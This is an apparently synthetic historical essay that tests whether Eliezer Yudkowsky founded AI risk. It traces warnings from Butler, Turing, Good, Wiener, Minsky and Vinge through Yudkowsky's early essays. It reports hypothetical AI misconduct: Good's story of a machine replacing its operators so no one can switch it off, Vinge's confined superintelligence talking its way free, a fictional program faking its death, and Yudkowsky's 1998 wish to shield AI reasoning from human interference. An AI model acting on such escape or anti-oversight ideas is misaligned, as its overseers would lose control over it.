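# Did Eliezer Yudkowsky single-handedly create the field of AI risk?

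## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a largely self-taught American writer and AI researcher who has warned for more than twenty years that machines more intelligent than people could kill everyone. Many of his admirers and critics say he founded the study of that danger. The sole-founder claim is the strict version, that he alone created the field of AI risk. In looser versions, he was its first organiser, its most influential figure or one of several founders.

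The AI risk field, also known as AI safety, consists of the people, ideas, organisations and money devoted to preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Writers on Yudkowsky use these terms interchangeably, which can change what they credit him with. Someone could have started alignment research without being the first to worry about dangerous machines, or the other way round.

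### Yudkowsky's career in outline

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979. He attended neither high school nor college, as TIME (2023) noted when it put him on its list of influential people in AI. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile profile for the New Statesman, Gareth Watkins (2025) traces his interests to his reading after he left school. A book by Ed Regis introduced him to transhumanism, the view that technology can and should take people beyond their biological limits. He took the idea of the singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee, from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

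Yudkowsky published his first essays in 1996, as a teenager. He also joined the Extropians list, a transhumanist e-mail list started in 1991, where he debated superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and others. He later set up his own e-mail list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), for advanced discussion of the singularity and of Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI designed to remain benevolent towards humans.

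The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, ethics and AI, for Overcoming Bias, an FHI-sponsored blog he shared with Hanson. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and AI, and the essays moved there. In March 2023 he reached a much larger audience with a TIME article that called for a total halt to the development of powerful AI. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

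### How people word the claim

In the month the book was published, Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that AI safety is a field Yudkowsky "more or less invented". "More or less" leaves room for predecessors, but it is unclear how much. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a speaker profile from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organiser of public debates, states without qualification that he "founded the field of AI Safety".

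The book's publishers describe Yudkowsky's role in different ways. Penguin's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an Australian author page, calls him the "founder of the field of AI risk" in the line advertising the book, but only "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment" in the biography above it. The British blurb, in Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls him and Soares "pioneering researchers in the field". In the United States, Hachette Book Group's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him "one of the founding researchers" of alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Penguin's biography and MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* open with the same phrase and both mention more than twenty years of influential work. They almost certainly draw on the same text, so they count as one source.

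TIME's 2023 profile describes Yudkowsky as "one of the founders of the field of AI alignment", and a note on his TIME author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". *Stopping AI development is not enough. Everything has to stop*, a report on his article by the Greek technology site iGuRu, repeats the note's sentence but changes "a founder" to "the founder". The change probably comes from translation and may not have been deliberate, since the same passage calls MIRI the "Institute for Engineering Intelligence Research", which looks like an English name translated into Greek and back. Even so, someone who read only iGuRu's version would think Yudkowsky is widely regarded as the field's sole founder.

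Critics tend to describe Yudkowsky as prominent, which is a weaker claim than saying he created the field. Watkins calls him a guru and "one of the key figures" behind the ideas of the AI industry. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, describes him as the "central figure" of the AI safety community, but someone can be central to a community he did not start. Sam Alton makes a claim about timing in his Spectator article *The end is nigh*, where he writes that Yudkowsky was "one of the first" to take superintelligent AI seriously. That would still be true if a dozen people had begun to do so in the same few years.

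Most people in this collection who use the description do so to support another point, and hardly anyone argues for the description itself. The *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that Yudkowsky "is the founder of AI safety" to explain why its author expected a clear account of the danger and was disappointed. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, the podcast host Liron Shapira uses the description to defend him. His guest, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienates the people her group needs to reach, and Shapira replies that this asks too much of "the man who laid the foundation for the AI safety movement". Barnett and colleagues need a central figure to respond to because they find no standard argument or single text that unites their opponents,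 so they answer Yudkowsky's book. Because both admirers and critics find a founder useful, the description's popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

### Six achievements inside one word

"Creating a field" covers at least six achievements, and different people can be responsible for each, sometimes decades apart. For each achievement, the table shows what would have to be true for Yudkowsky to be solely responsible and what kind of finding would show that he wasn't.

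| Achievement | What sole authorship requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the danger | Nobody argued in print before him that machines smarter than people might do catastrophic harm | An earlier dated text by someone else with that argument |
| Framing the technical problem | He turned the worry into questions that researchers could work on, and nobody else did so independently | A contemporary with an equivalent formulation, or a debt that he acknowledges |
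| Building an organisation | He alone started the first body devoted to the danger and made it work, and later bodies grew out of it | Colleagues who did indispensable work, or an institute with separate origins |
| Gathering a community | People came to the subject through his lists, blogs and books | An earlier group that already discussed it, or other routes that brought in comparable numbers |
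| Raising money | Donors gave because he persuaded them | Donors whom other people persuaded, or who reached the subject by themselves |
| Producing research others use | Later researchers build mainly on his results and methods | Widely used results and methods that owe him little |

The test of who first stated the danger depends heavily on how the danger is worded. A wording as broad as "machines might turn on their makers" would make many novelists founders, while one that includes the details of Friendly AI would make Yudkowsky the founder by definition. A fair test requires a serious argument, outside fiction, that a machine more intelligent than people could do lasting harm to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky borrowed the mechanism at the centre of his early case from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had already described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design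 better machines soon leaves human intelligence far behind. Whether Good and others also drew out the danger can be checked in their writings.

It is harder to judge who framed the problem than who raised it first, because a good framing soon looks obvious. Framing here means turning the worry that AI could go badly into a question that might have a technical answer, such as how to give a system goals that it will keep while it rewrites itself. Shared vocabulary is useful evidence of who did this. If people who had never read Yudkowsky were asking the same question in other words, then he named a problem that others had also found.

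In short biographies, TIME writes that Yudkowsky founded the institute, while IAI, Penguin and MIRI itself call him a "co-founder". The year of its founding, 2000, may also be too early a date for the start of the field. The institute was set up to build a superintelligence, so it is hard to call it the first AI safety organisation before its mission changed. Watkins gives its original goal as the creation of a transhuman AI, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records a shift from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. TIME's author note dates Yudkowsky's work on alignment from 2001, a year after the founding.

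Funding needs a slightly different standard, because no one who relies on donations finances a field alone. Timelines Wiki names two key funders of the early groups, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It helps to ask who persuaded each man to give, and whether he would have paid for similar work under other leadership.

Some critics credit Yudkowsky with as much influence on research as his admirers do. Watkins writes that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up to study the control of superhuman systems, took the idea of aligning AI with human values from Yudkowsky "and ran with it". He offers no documents or testimony to support this. The claim needs support from citations or the recollections of people who were on the team.

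Few fields have one person who would pass all six tests. Game theory is usually credited to two founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and modern academic cryptography to half a dozen or more. The sole-founder claim covers everything in the table, so one clear failure refutes its strict form. The looser versions are harder to refute. Yudkowsky could still be the first organiser if others stated the danger before him but nobody organised around it. To be one of several founders, he needs only to have played a substantial part in some of the six. "Most influential" is a comparison, so establishing it also requires similar evidence about Bostrom and the others.

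The answer also depends on the period. Timelines Wiki treats the years up to 2012 as an early phase with close ties to transhumanism, and 2013 to 2022 as the time when AI safety became mainstream, with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the founding of OpenAI and much more money. The case for Yudkowsky as founder is strongest for the early phase. If "the field" means the large professional body of researchers that exists now, there are many more people to credit.

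### What each kind of evidence can show

Dated texts are the best evidence of priority because they show who wrote what and when. They also help correct later accounts, which often confuse the order of events. Watkins, for example, says Yudkowsky started LessWrong before the Singularity Institute, but the institute came nine years earlier. A reader who trusted Watkins's order would conclude that Yudkowsky first gained a large readership and then built an organisation on it. But dates don't measure influence. An author can publish an argument decades before anyone else and still have no effect on the field because nobody read it.

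Testimony fills part of that gap. A researcher or donor who says that Yudkowsky's essays brought him into the field is reporting something that no archive would preserve. But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, so he can report only the influence he perceived. Someone who first met the argument on LessWrong in 2010 might have met it in *Superintelligence* four years later. The sample is also likely to be biased, because a search for witnesses where Yudkowsky wrote will mostly find people he reached. Praise from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, has the same limits, and the speaker may also have a public image to protect.

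Yudkowsky's statements are more credible when he credits a predecessor or colleague than when he describes his own importance, because he has a personal interest in getting the credit himself.

Institutional records, such as tax filings, staff lists and accounts, are reliable sources for dates, posts and sums. They can settle whether an organisation had other officers or how much a donor gave, but they don't record the conversations that persuaded the donor to give. Citation counts and surveys can also miss influence, because they measure what people read or remember. A person who worked mostly through blog posts and private argument may be cited little in academic journals despite having shaped the thinking of researchers who publish in them.

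None of this addresses whether the field would exist without Yudkowsky, which is the question many people have in mind when they call someone a founder. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they not acted. We can observe only what happened, so any estimate of that difference depends on assumptions about the alternative.

The same historical record can support very different estimates of Yudkowsky's impact, depending on what we assume would have happened without him. One measure is how much earlier a standing organisation began working on AI risk because of him. We can assume, generously to Yudkowsky, that the Singularity Institute was doing so from 2000. If Bostrom would have opened FHI in 2005 and studied AI there anyway, Yudkowsky's impact is five years. If, without the Singularity Institute nearby, FHI would still have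 opened in 2005 but spent its first decade on other catastrophes, his impact is fifteen years.

Someone can therefore be the sole creator of a field without having been necessary to it. Ray Solomonoff published the central ideas of algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly a computer program can describe an object, in 1960. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at much the same ideas independently within the decade, so without Solomonoff the subject would have started only a few years later. Independent discoveries like these are the best available evidence about $Y_0$, so it matters who was working on AI risk before they had heard of Yudkowsky. Finding no such people would be evidence that he was necessary, but weaker evidence, because people often leave a problem alone when they see that somebody is already working on it.

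## Published warnings before 1996

In 1959, twenty years before Yudkowsky was born, I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines might exterminate the human race. By 1996, when Yudkowsky published his first essays, at least six other writers had discussed machines escaping human control or displacing people altogether, among them Alan Turing and two well-known MIT professors. The strict claim that Yudkowsky founded the field alone therefore fails if it requires him to have stated the danger first. But the older texts left large gaps for others to fill.

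### From Butler to Wiener

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) is a timeline of early warnings by Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011. It opens with *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler thought people were creating their own successors. Each improvement gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to do for them what intellect had done for humans, until we became "the inferior race". He proposed destroying every machine, but he was a satirist, so it is hard to tell how serious he was. He also expected the change to take ages, and he did not explain what goals the machines would have.

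Turing took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, since they would never die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This passage comes from the talk, not from Turing's more famous 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The talk's date is approximate, because the programme, *The '51 Society*, began in 1951 and ran for several years. Turing didn't argue that a takeover would be a disaster. He pictured people with plenty to do, trying to understand what the machines were telling them, and he proposed no precautions.

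The idea of a sudden takeoff has a separate history. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build automata more capable than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". He did not conclude that this was dangerous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

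Good's warning is the earliest entry in Muehlhauser's timeline that clearly counts as a serious warning relevant to the claim. Good was writing nonfiction about machines that exceed human ability, and he thought they might cause human extinction. He looked for a solution in the machine's goals, as alignment researchers still do, but he wrote only one sentence about it and proposed no method.

Good's best-known statement of the idea is *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any man, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He repeated the intelligence explosion argument and concluded that people would never need to invent anything again. Writers often end the quotation there, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post, includes his condition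 that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point. The condition is less reassuring than it sounds, since a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already largely under control.

According to a Gizmodo article, people also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. He evidently thought at the time that delay was dangerous too. Most of the paper is about a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memories, which Good thought a designer would need to understand. Good called the paper speculative and offered no blueprint.

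Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued his case in more detail. He presented it in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, then published it in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

Wiener thought people dismissed Butler because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers haven't put in. On that view, the makers can always step in and change its course. Wiener replied that a draughts program of the day could learn to beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training, with tactics the programmer hadn't foreseen. Machines also work faster than people can follow, so we may understand what one is doing only after it has finished. An off switch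 doesn't solve this, because we may not know when to use it until it is too late. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who can't stand up because his muscles, though sound, send back no information about their position.

Wiener wrote that if nobody can intervene in time, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", and gave examples of how the two can differ. A machine that learns to fight from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival if the rules of the game don't match what the country wants. A bottle factory set to maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death.

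This is very close to the question alignment researchers ask today. Wiener had no method for answering it, and ended with general advice to think hard about where new powers may lead. Unlike Good's, his argument didn't depend on superintelligence. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level "for a long time at least", but thought that fast machines could cause disasters anyway. He also thought each advance in machines brought Butler's catastrophe nearer, because complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. As an example, he wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners.

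### Good's case for an association

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), a survey of computers and their future uses in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He argued that even if the chance of having one soon was small, the consequences for good or ill would be so enormous that it wasn't too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose.

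Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power supply. Muehlhauser reproduces Good's answer, a short story in which the machine removes the threat by stages:

1. The machine recommends who should be appointed as its operators, and recommends paying them well.
2. It picks older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces those operators with robots, so that nobody is left who would switch it off.
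4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, has them imprisoned or executed later.

The machine needs no force in the early steps because it only gives advice, and its owners might well accept each piece for ordinary reasons. A power switch protects people only as long as whoever controls it is willing to use it, and a machine cleverer than its owners can influence who controls the switch. Good concluded that we must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as we should with politicians.

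Good assumed that the machine would want to stay on but did not explain why. Later writers pointed out that a machine with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. Good also did not explain how anyone could inspect a machine's motives or choose them in advance.

Good was also calmer about extinction than most people who now work on AI risk. He wrote that if the machines took over and people died out, the society of machines might remain complex and interesting, but it would be pointless if none of them were conscious. He gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero and preferred it to societies in which most people live in misery, which he thought had negative value.

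By 1980, nobody had started the association Good proposed. The first organisation that might count is the Extropy Institute, founded in 1991, but it was a transhumanist body whose members were just as interested in nanotechnology and in freezing the dead for later revival. The next is the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. That was thirty years after Good's proposal, a delay relevant to whether anyone other than Yudkowsky would have founded such a body. As far as the record shows, Good's paper had little to do with either organisation. In 2012 a LessWrong contributor recalled that the paper had been briefly famous for revealing details of Good's secret wartime work, and claimed that no article published before then had cited it for its discussion of superintelligence.

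In 1982 Good imagined giving a machine many examples of ethical behaviour and ethical discussion, and having it work out general theories detailed enough to apply in most realistic situations. Of the pre-1996 writing this history covers, this proposal comes closest to a technical research plan. Good knew that philosophers had failed to settle ethical questions in 2,500 years, and he couldn't rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. That option has the same weakness as his 1965 condition, because people would have to trust the machine before it had worked out how to make itself trustworthy.

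### Minsky, Moravec and Vinge

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research and MIT's AI laboratory, had doubts about controlling intelligent machines well before he wrote about the subject at length. In a remark in *The Mind of the Machine*, he called it unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as humans and then stop. He left open whether humans could keep "some sort of control" over them.

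Minsky gave a fuller warning in the afterword he wrote in 1984 for Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. He argued that when we tell a servant what we want and leave the method to him, he may misread the goal, and the more methods he has to choose from, the more can go wrong. He added that our goals are themselves ambiguous, so we deceive ourselves when we think we know what we want and merely can't express it. He said the "ultimate risk" comes from goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful, because the slightest careless design could put the machine's goals ahead of ours.

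Minsky combined Wiener's problem of machines that carry out wishes literally with Good's idea of machines that improve themselves, and added that there may be no clear wish for the machine to carry out. This combination is the core of the case Yudkowsky later made. Minsky was as well placed as anyone to turn it into a research topic, but he proposed no work on it in the afterword.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, accepted the danger but still recommended building intelligent machines quickly. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that they "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competing with us. But he thought we had very little choice, since sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would threaten humanity as well, and a larger, more capable and more diverse culture stood a better chance of surviving.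 He cared about the survival of the culture, which machines could carry on without us. He offered no way to make the machines safe, and his argument leaves no role for a safety field.

Vinge, from whom Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity, was a computer science professor and novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued against the hope that a superintelligence could be physically confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Good had earlier described a machine escaping the off switch in much the same way.

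The table compares these texts against four of the achievements in the sole-founder claim, with organisation and community sharing a column. It omits money and usable technical results because none of these writers is known to have produced either for AI risk.

| Text | Stating the danger | Framing the technical problem | Organisation or community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines become masters; possibly satire | No | No |
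| Turing, about 1951 | Machines take control; harm not argued | No | No |
| Good, 1959 | Extermination possible | Give machines the aim of serving people | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | Disaster from fast machines; dominance later | Match the machine's purpose to what we want | No |
| Good, 1965 | Implied by the need for docility | No | No |
| Good, 1970 | Takeover, possible extinction | Watch motives, since an off switch may fail | Proposed an association |
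| Good, 1982 | Taken for granted | Learn ethics from examples | No |
| Minsky, 1984 | Machines put their goals ahead of ours | Ambiguous wishes in self-improving programs | No |
| Moravec, 1988 | Threat to human existence | No | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superintelligence escapes confinement | Shows why one safeguard fails | Stimulated discussion online |

### Were these only scattered remarks?

A defender of the sole-founder claim can reply that a few remarks over 130 years, with no institution or research programme behind them, don't make a field. Much of this is true. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), an academic history of the subject, calls most of the thinking before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative" and quotes Turing's admission in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. It places research centres,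 online communities and a more standard vocabulary in a second era, and names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as that era's two main figures.

Several early AI researchers believed that they or their colleagues would succeed in building AI between the 1950s and the 1970s, yet few of them showed much interest in safety. None of the writers in the table worked mainly on AI risk. Good wrote about it most often, but usually only in a few paragraphs of a paper on another subject.

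These authors knew of one another and developed a shared set of ideas, though slowly and without any plan, so it is less fair to call their warnings "scattered". Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had worked alongside Turing. Minsky wrote his warning for a book by Vinge and compared the danger to the plots of earlier science fiction. Vinge quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine and traced the word "singularity" to a conversation with von Neumann recorded by the mathematician Stan Ulam. Good wrote about the subject in 1959, 1962, 1965, 1970 and 1982.

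These warnings also reached large audiences. Turing spoke on national radio, and Wiener published in a leading scientific journal. Wiener then repeated his warning to general readers in a magazine interview headed *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. The same feature included the standard objection from a Dr Fano, who compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands, and said that trying to stop computers would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea.

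By 1993, most of the argument for AI risk had been published, including the ideas that machines could design better machines, carry out a badly worded wish, and talk their way past the people guarding them. There were no institutes or grants devoted to the problem. These earlier warnings show that Yudkowsky was not the first to state the danger, and they weaken the claim that he framed the problem alone, since Wiener and Minsky had the core of it. They leave open the looser claim that he was the first to organise work on it.

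His claim to have gathered the first community is weaker. The Extropians list was five years old when his first essays appeared, and Muehlhauser describes hundreds of discussions there in which members proposed important new ideas. It is hard to establish how many of those came before 1996, because subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, and nobody can publish them without permission from everyone involved. Muehlhauser wrote that the public archive starts in 1998, but after a reader pointed out that it included posts from 1996 and 1997, he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Some unrecorded discussion also took place at MIT's AI laboratory before the web became popular. An earlier group may therefore have taken the danger seriously and left almost no record.

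### Muehlhauser's timeline and its readers

Muehlhauser published two histories on LessWrong in 2012, first a narrative and then the timeline. He introduced the timeline by writing that the ideas "did not appear all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had grown and changed over many decades as they passed from one mind to another. He wrote this even though he was the institute's executive director and had good reason to credit its founder with starting the field. In the narrative, he judged that Vinge had probably done more than anyone else to spur discussion of AI risk, particularly on the early e-mail lists.

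The timeline has thirteen dated entries from 1863 to 1993, several of them from fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots destroy humanity. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and protect them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads through computer networks, improves its own intelligence, gathers resources and fakes its death to grow in secret.

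Two lesser-known warnings appeared in nonfiction. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that governments would race to build superhuman machines, and that each would then have to choose between restricting its machine's information, which would make the machine less effective, and handing it control of the country. He expected the race to end in a single worldwide dictatorship, because any nation that held back risked domination by one that went ahead. D. F. Jones based his novel *Colossus*, published the same year, on a similar race. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that any merely intelligent person could predict which.

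Muehlhauser's method probably makes the older writers look more like modern ones than they were. He searched older work for ideas that were current in 2012 and described what he found in 2012 terms. For example, he says Ryan's program makes a "treacherous turn", a term Bostrom was about to publish for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, but Ryan was writing a plot twist for a novel, not making a prediction. One commenter also complained that the list was cherry-picked because it left out the many qualified people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such criticism from before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody bothers to rebut an idea before it becomes popular. Neither objection affects Good or Wiener, who stated the warning in their own words.

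Another commenter doubted that the timeline had been worth writing, arguing that knowing who first had an idea doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. Muehlhauser answered that an accurate history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and improve estimates of how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He didn't say whom he meant, but readers of the narrative had already objected to how it presented Yudkowsky. Its biographical section on him began with his childhood, which some found embarrassing. One reader thought it premature to raise him to "the pantheon of history" and suggested a heading about his contributions instead.

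A third reader joked that the narrative had cut his hero worship of Yudkowsky by between 20 and 40 per cent. One comment can't show what readers in general believed, but it does suggest that a regular reader of Yudkowsky's own site could learn something about his predecessors from an outline of this kind. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, keeps a copy of the timeline, Muehlhauser (2012). Muehlhauser later worked there, so the copy is little evidence of how widely other people read it.

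Muehlhauser also searched the old literature on the remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, and he reported that he found none. Yudkowsky's admirers could take this as evidence that his circle had gone well beyond its predecessors, but it is just as consistent with the circle having absorbed their ideas, directly or through writers such as Vinge.

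## Yudkowsky's early essays and their sources

Yudkowsky's first essay on superintelligence is a poor starting point for dating AI safety, because in it he argued for creating superintelligence as quickly as possible. He announced the essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, on the Extropians list in November 1996, when he was 17. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he said he wanted to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He also offered them "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

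Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) named the books behind the essay. He had grown up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and dreamed of uploading his mind, building his own planet and exploring the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. When he reached the passage on the singularity on page 47, he decided at once that Vinge was right and knew how he would spend his life. He wrote the essay a few months later, and by 1998 he thought he had got "large chunks of it wrong". He didn't mention Minsky's afterword to *True Names*, so it is unclear whether he had read Minsky's warning.

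The essay included a short argument for explosive growth. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total time is finite:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}$$

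In theory, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985, in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*.

Hanson criticized the argument in a September 1998 e-mail discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the time needed to double computer speed had not shortened to match. He also doubted that having twice as many people work on computer hardware would halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He still expected explosive growth, because the calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

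### Hanson's symposium on Vinge

The exchange was part of a symposium that Hanson organised on Vinge's 1993 essay. He invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment. Thirteen of them did, Vinge responded, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list.

Yudkowsky began his comment by warning that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". He reasoned that nobody yet knew what was ultimately good, but that a superintelligence would be better able to work it out and more likely to act on the answer. He concluded that creating one was the best purpose available for now. If it exterminated people, he wrote, its reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree with them if they were intelligent enough to understand.

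This argument works only if there are moral facts to discover and a sufficiently intelligent mind would act on them. Yudkowsky admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was instead a product of evolution that varied between observers.

He also opposed giving an AI fixed goals. He credited the novelists Greg Egan and Isaac Asimov with the point that an order to serve humans fails if the machine's definition of "humans" comes to include robots, or its definition of "serve" comes to mean exterminate. Wiener and Minsky had seen a similar problem and concluded that people should be more careful about what they ask for, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that they should impose no goals at all. He wanted the AI to start with an interim goal that rested entirely on reasoning, so that if the reasoning failed, the machine would have no goal and would become inert.

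Bostrom's comment was much closer to what Yudkowsky believes today. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier goal, because a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He wrote that it could see its sole purpose as turning the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He wasn't alarmed by this, because he thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

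Even so, Bostrom had separated intelligence from goodness, which Yudkowsky had not yet done. Most later arguments for AI risk depend on that separation. The two men were on the same e-mail list, so neither developed his ideas in isolation, but Bostrom is unlikely to have learned this idea from Yudkowsky, who was arguing the opposite in the same symposium.

### Coding a Transhuman AI

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, raised the objection that most influenced Yudkowsky. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that AI would reach the human level, but he didn't see why it should then quickly go far beyond it. People already have human-level intelligence, he observed, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves any smarter.

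Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a self-improving AI that would affect the answer, and at about three in the morning he realised that the list should be a separate page. He announced the half-finished result on 7 September 1998, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, and credited More with prompting it. An hour later Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, posted his reply to More, which went roughly as follows:

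1. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, so it would already be well beyond human when it matched people in everything else.
2. How intelligent it is depends on its computing power and on how efficiently it uses that power.
3. A more intelligent AI is better at improving its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again on the same hardware.
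4. Progress is likely to stall until the AI understands its own architecture. Once it does, its intelligence rises sharply.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how sharp the rise could be. Suppose programmers build a crude AI that needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it learns to use that power as efficiently as the brain does, it can maintain its old level of intelligence with 1 per cent of its hardware and use the rest to become smarter. He accepted that an AI might get stuck at the human level, but thought it could stay there for ten years at most.

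Yudkowsky answered More's objection about evidence with a model, but he had no measurements of how much intelligence each gain in efficiency would bring. If the gains shrank quickly enough, the process would level off. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), the longer page from which he took the reply, he called his conclusions "educated guesses". Elsewhere in the discussion he was bolder, writing that he thought he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He believed in the singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it", though he added that others might be able to do it too.

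The 1998 text had sections on interim goals and on why an AI should have no "Asimov Laws", the built-in rules of obedience from Asimov's robot stories. Yudkowsky was therefore working on how to design an AI's goals three years before he published a theory of Friendly AI. In 1998 he wanted to protect the AI's reasoning from human interference.

### A plan to get there sooner

By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that people would survive. In the post where he named Regis and Vinge, he wrote that he was still sure superintelligent minds would be ethical, but that efficiency might require them to take people apart for spare atoms. He was not yet warning anyone against this danger, and he saw it as no reason to delay. Humanity would die out eventually anyway, he argued, and it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. His commitment stayed much the same whether he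 put the chance of a bad outcome at zero or 90 per cent. Moravec had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier.

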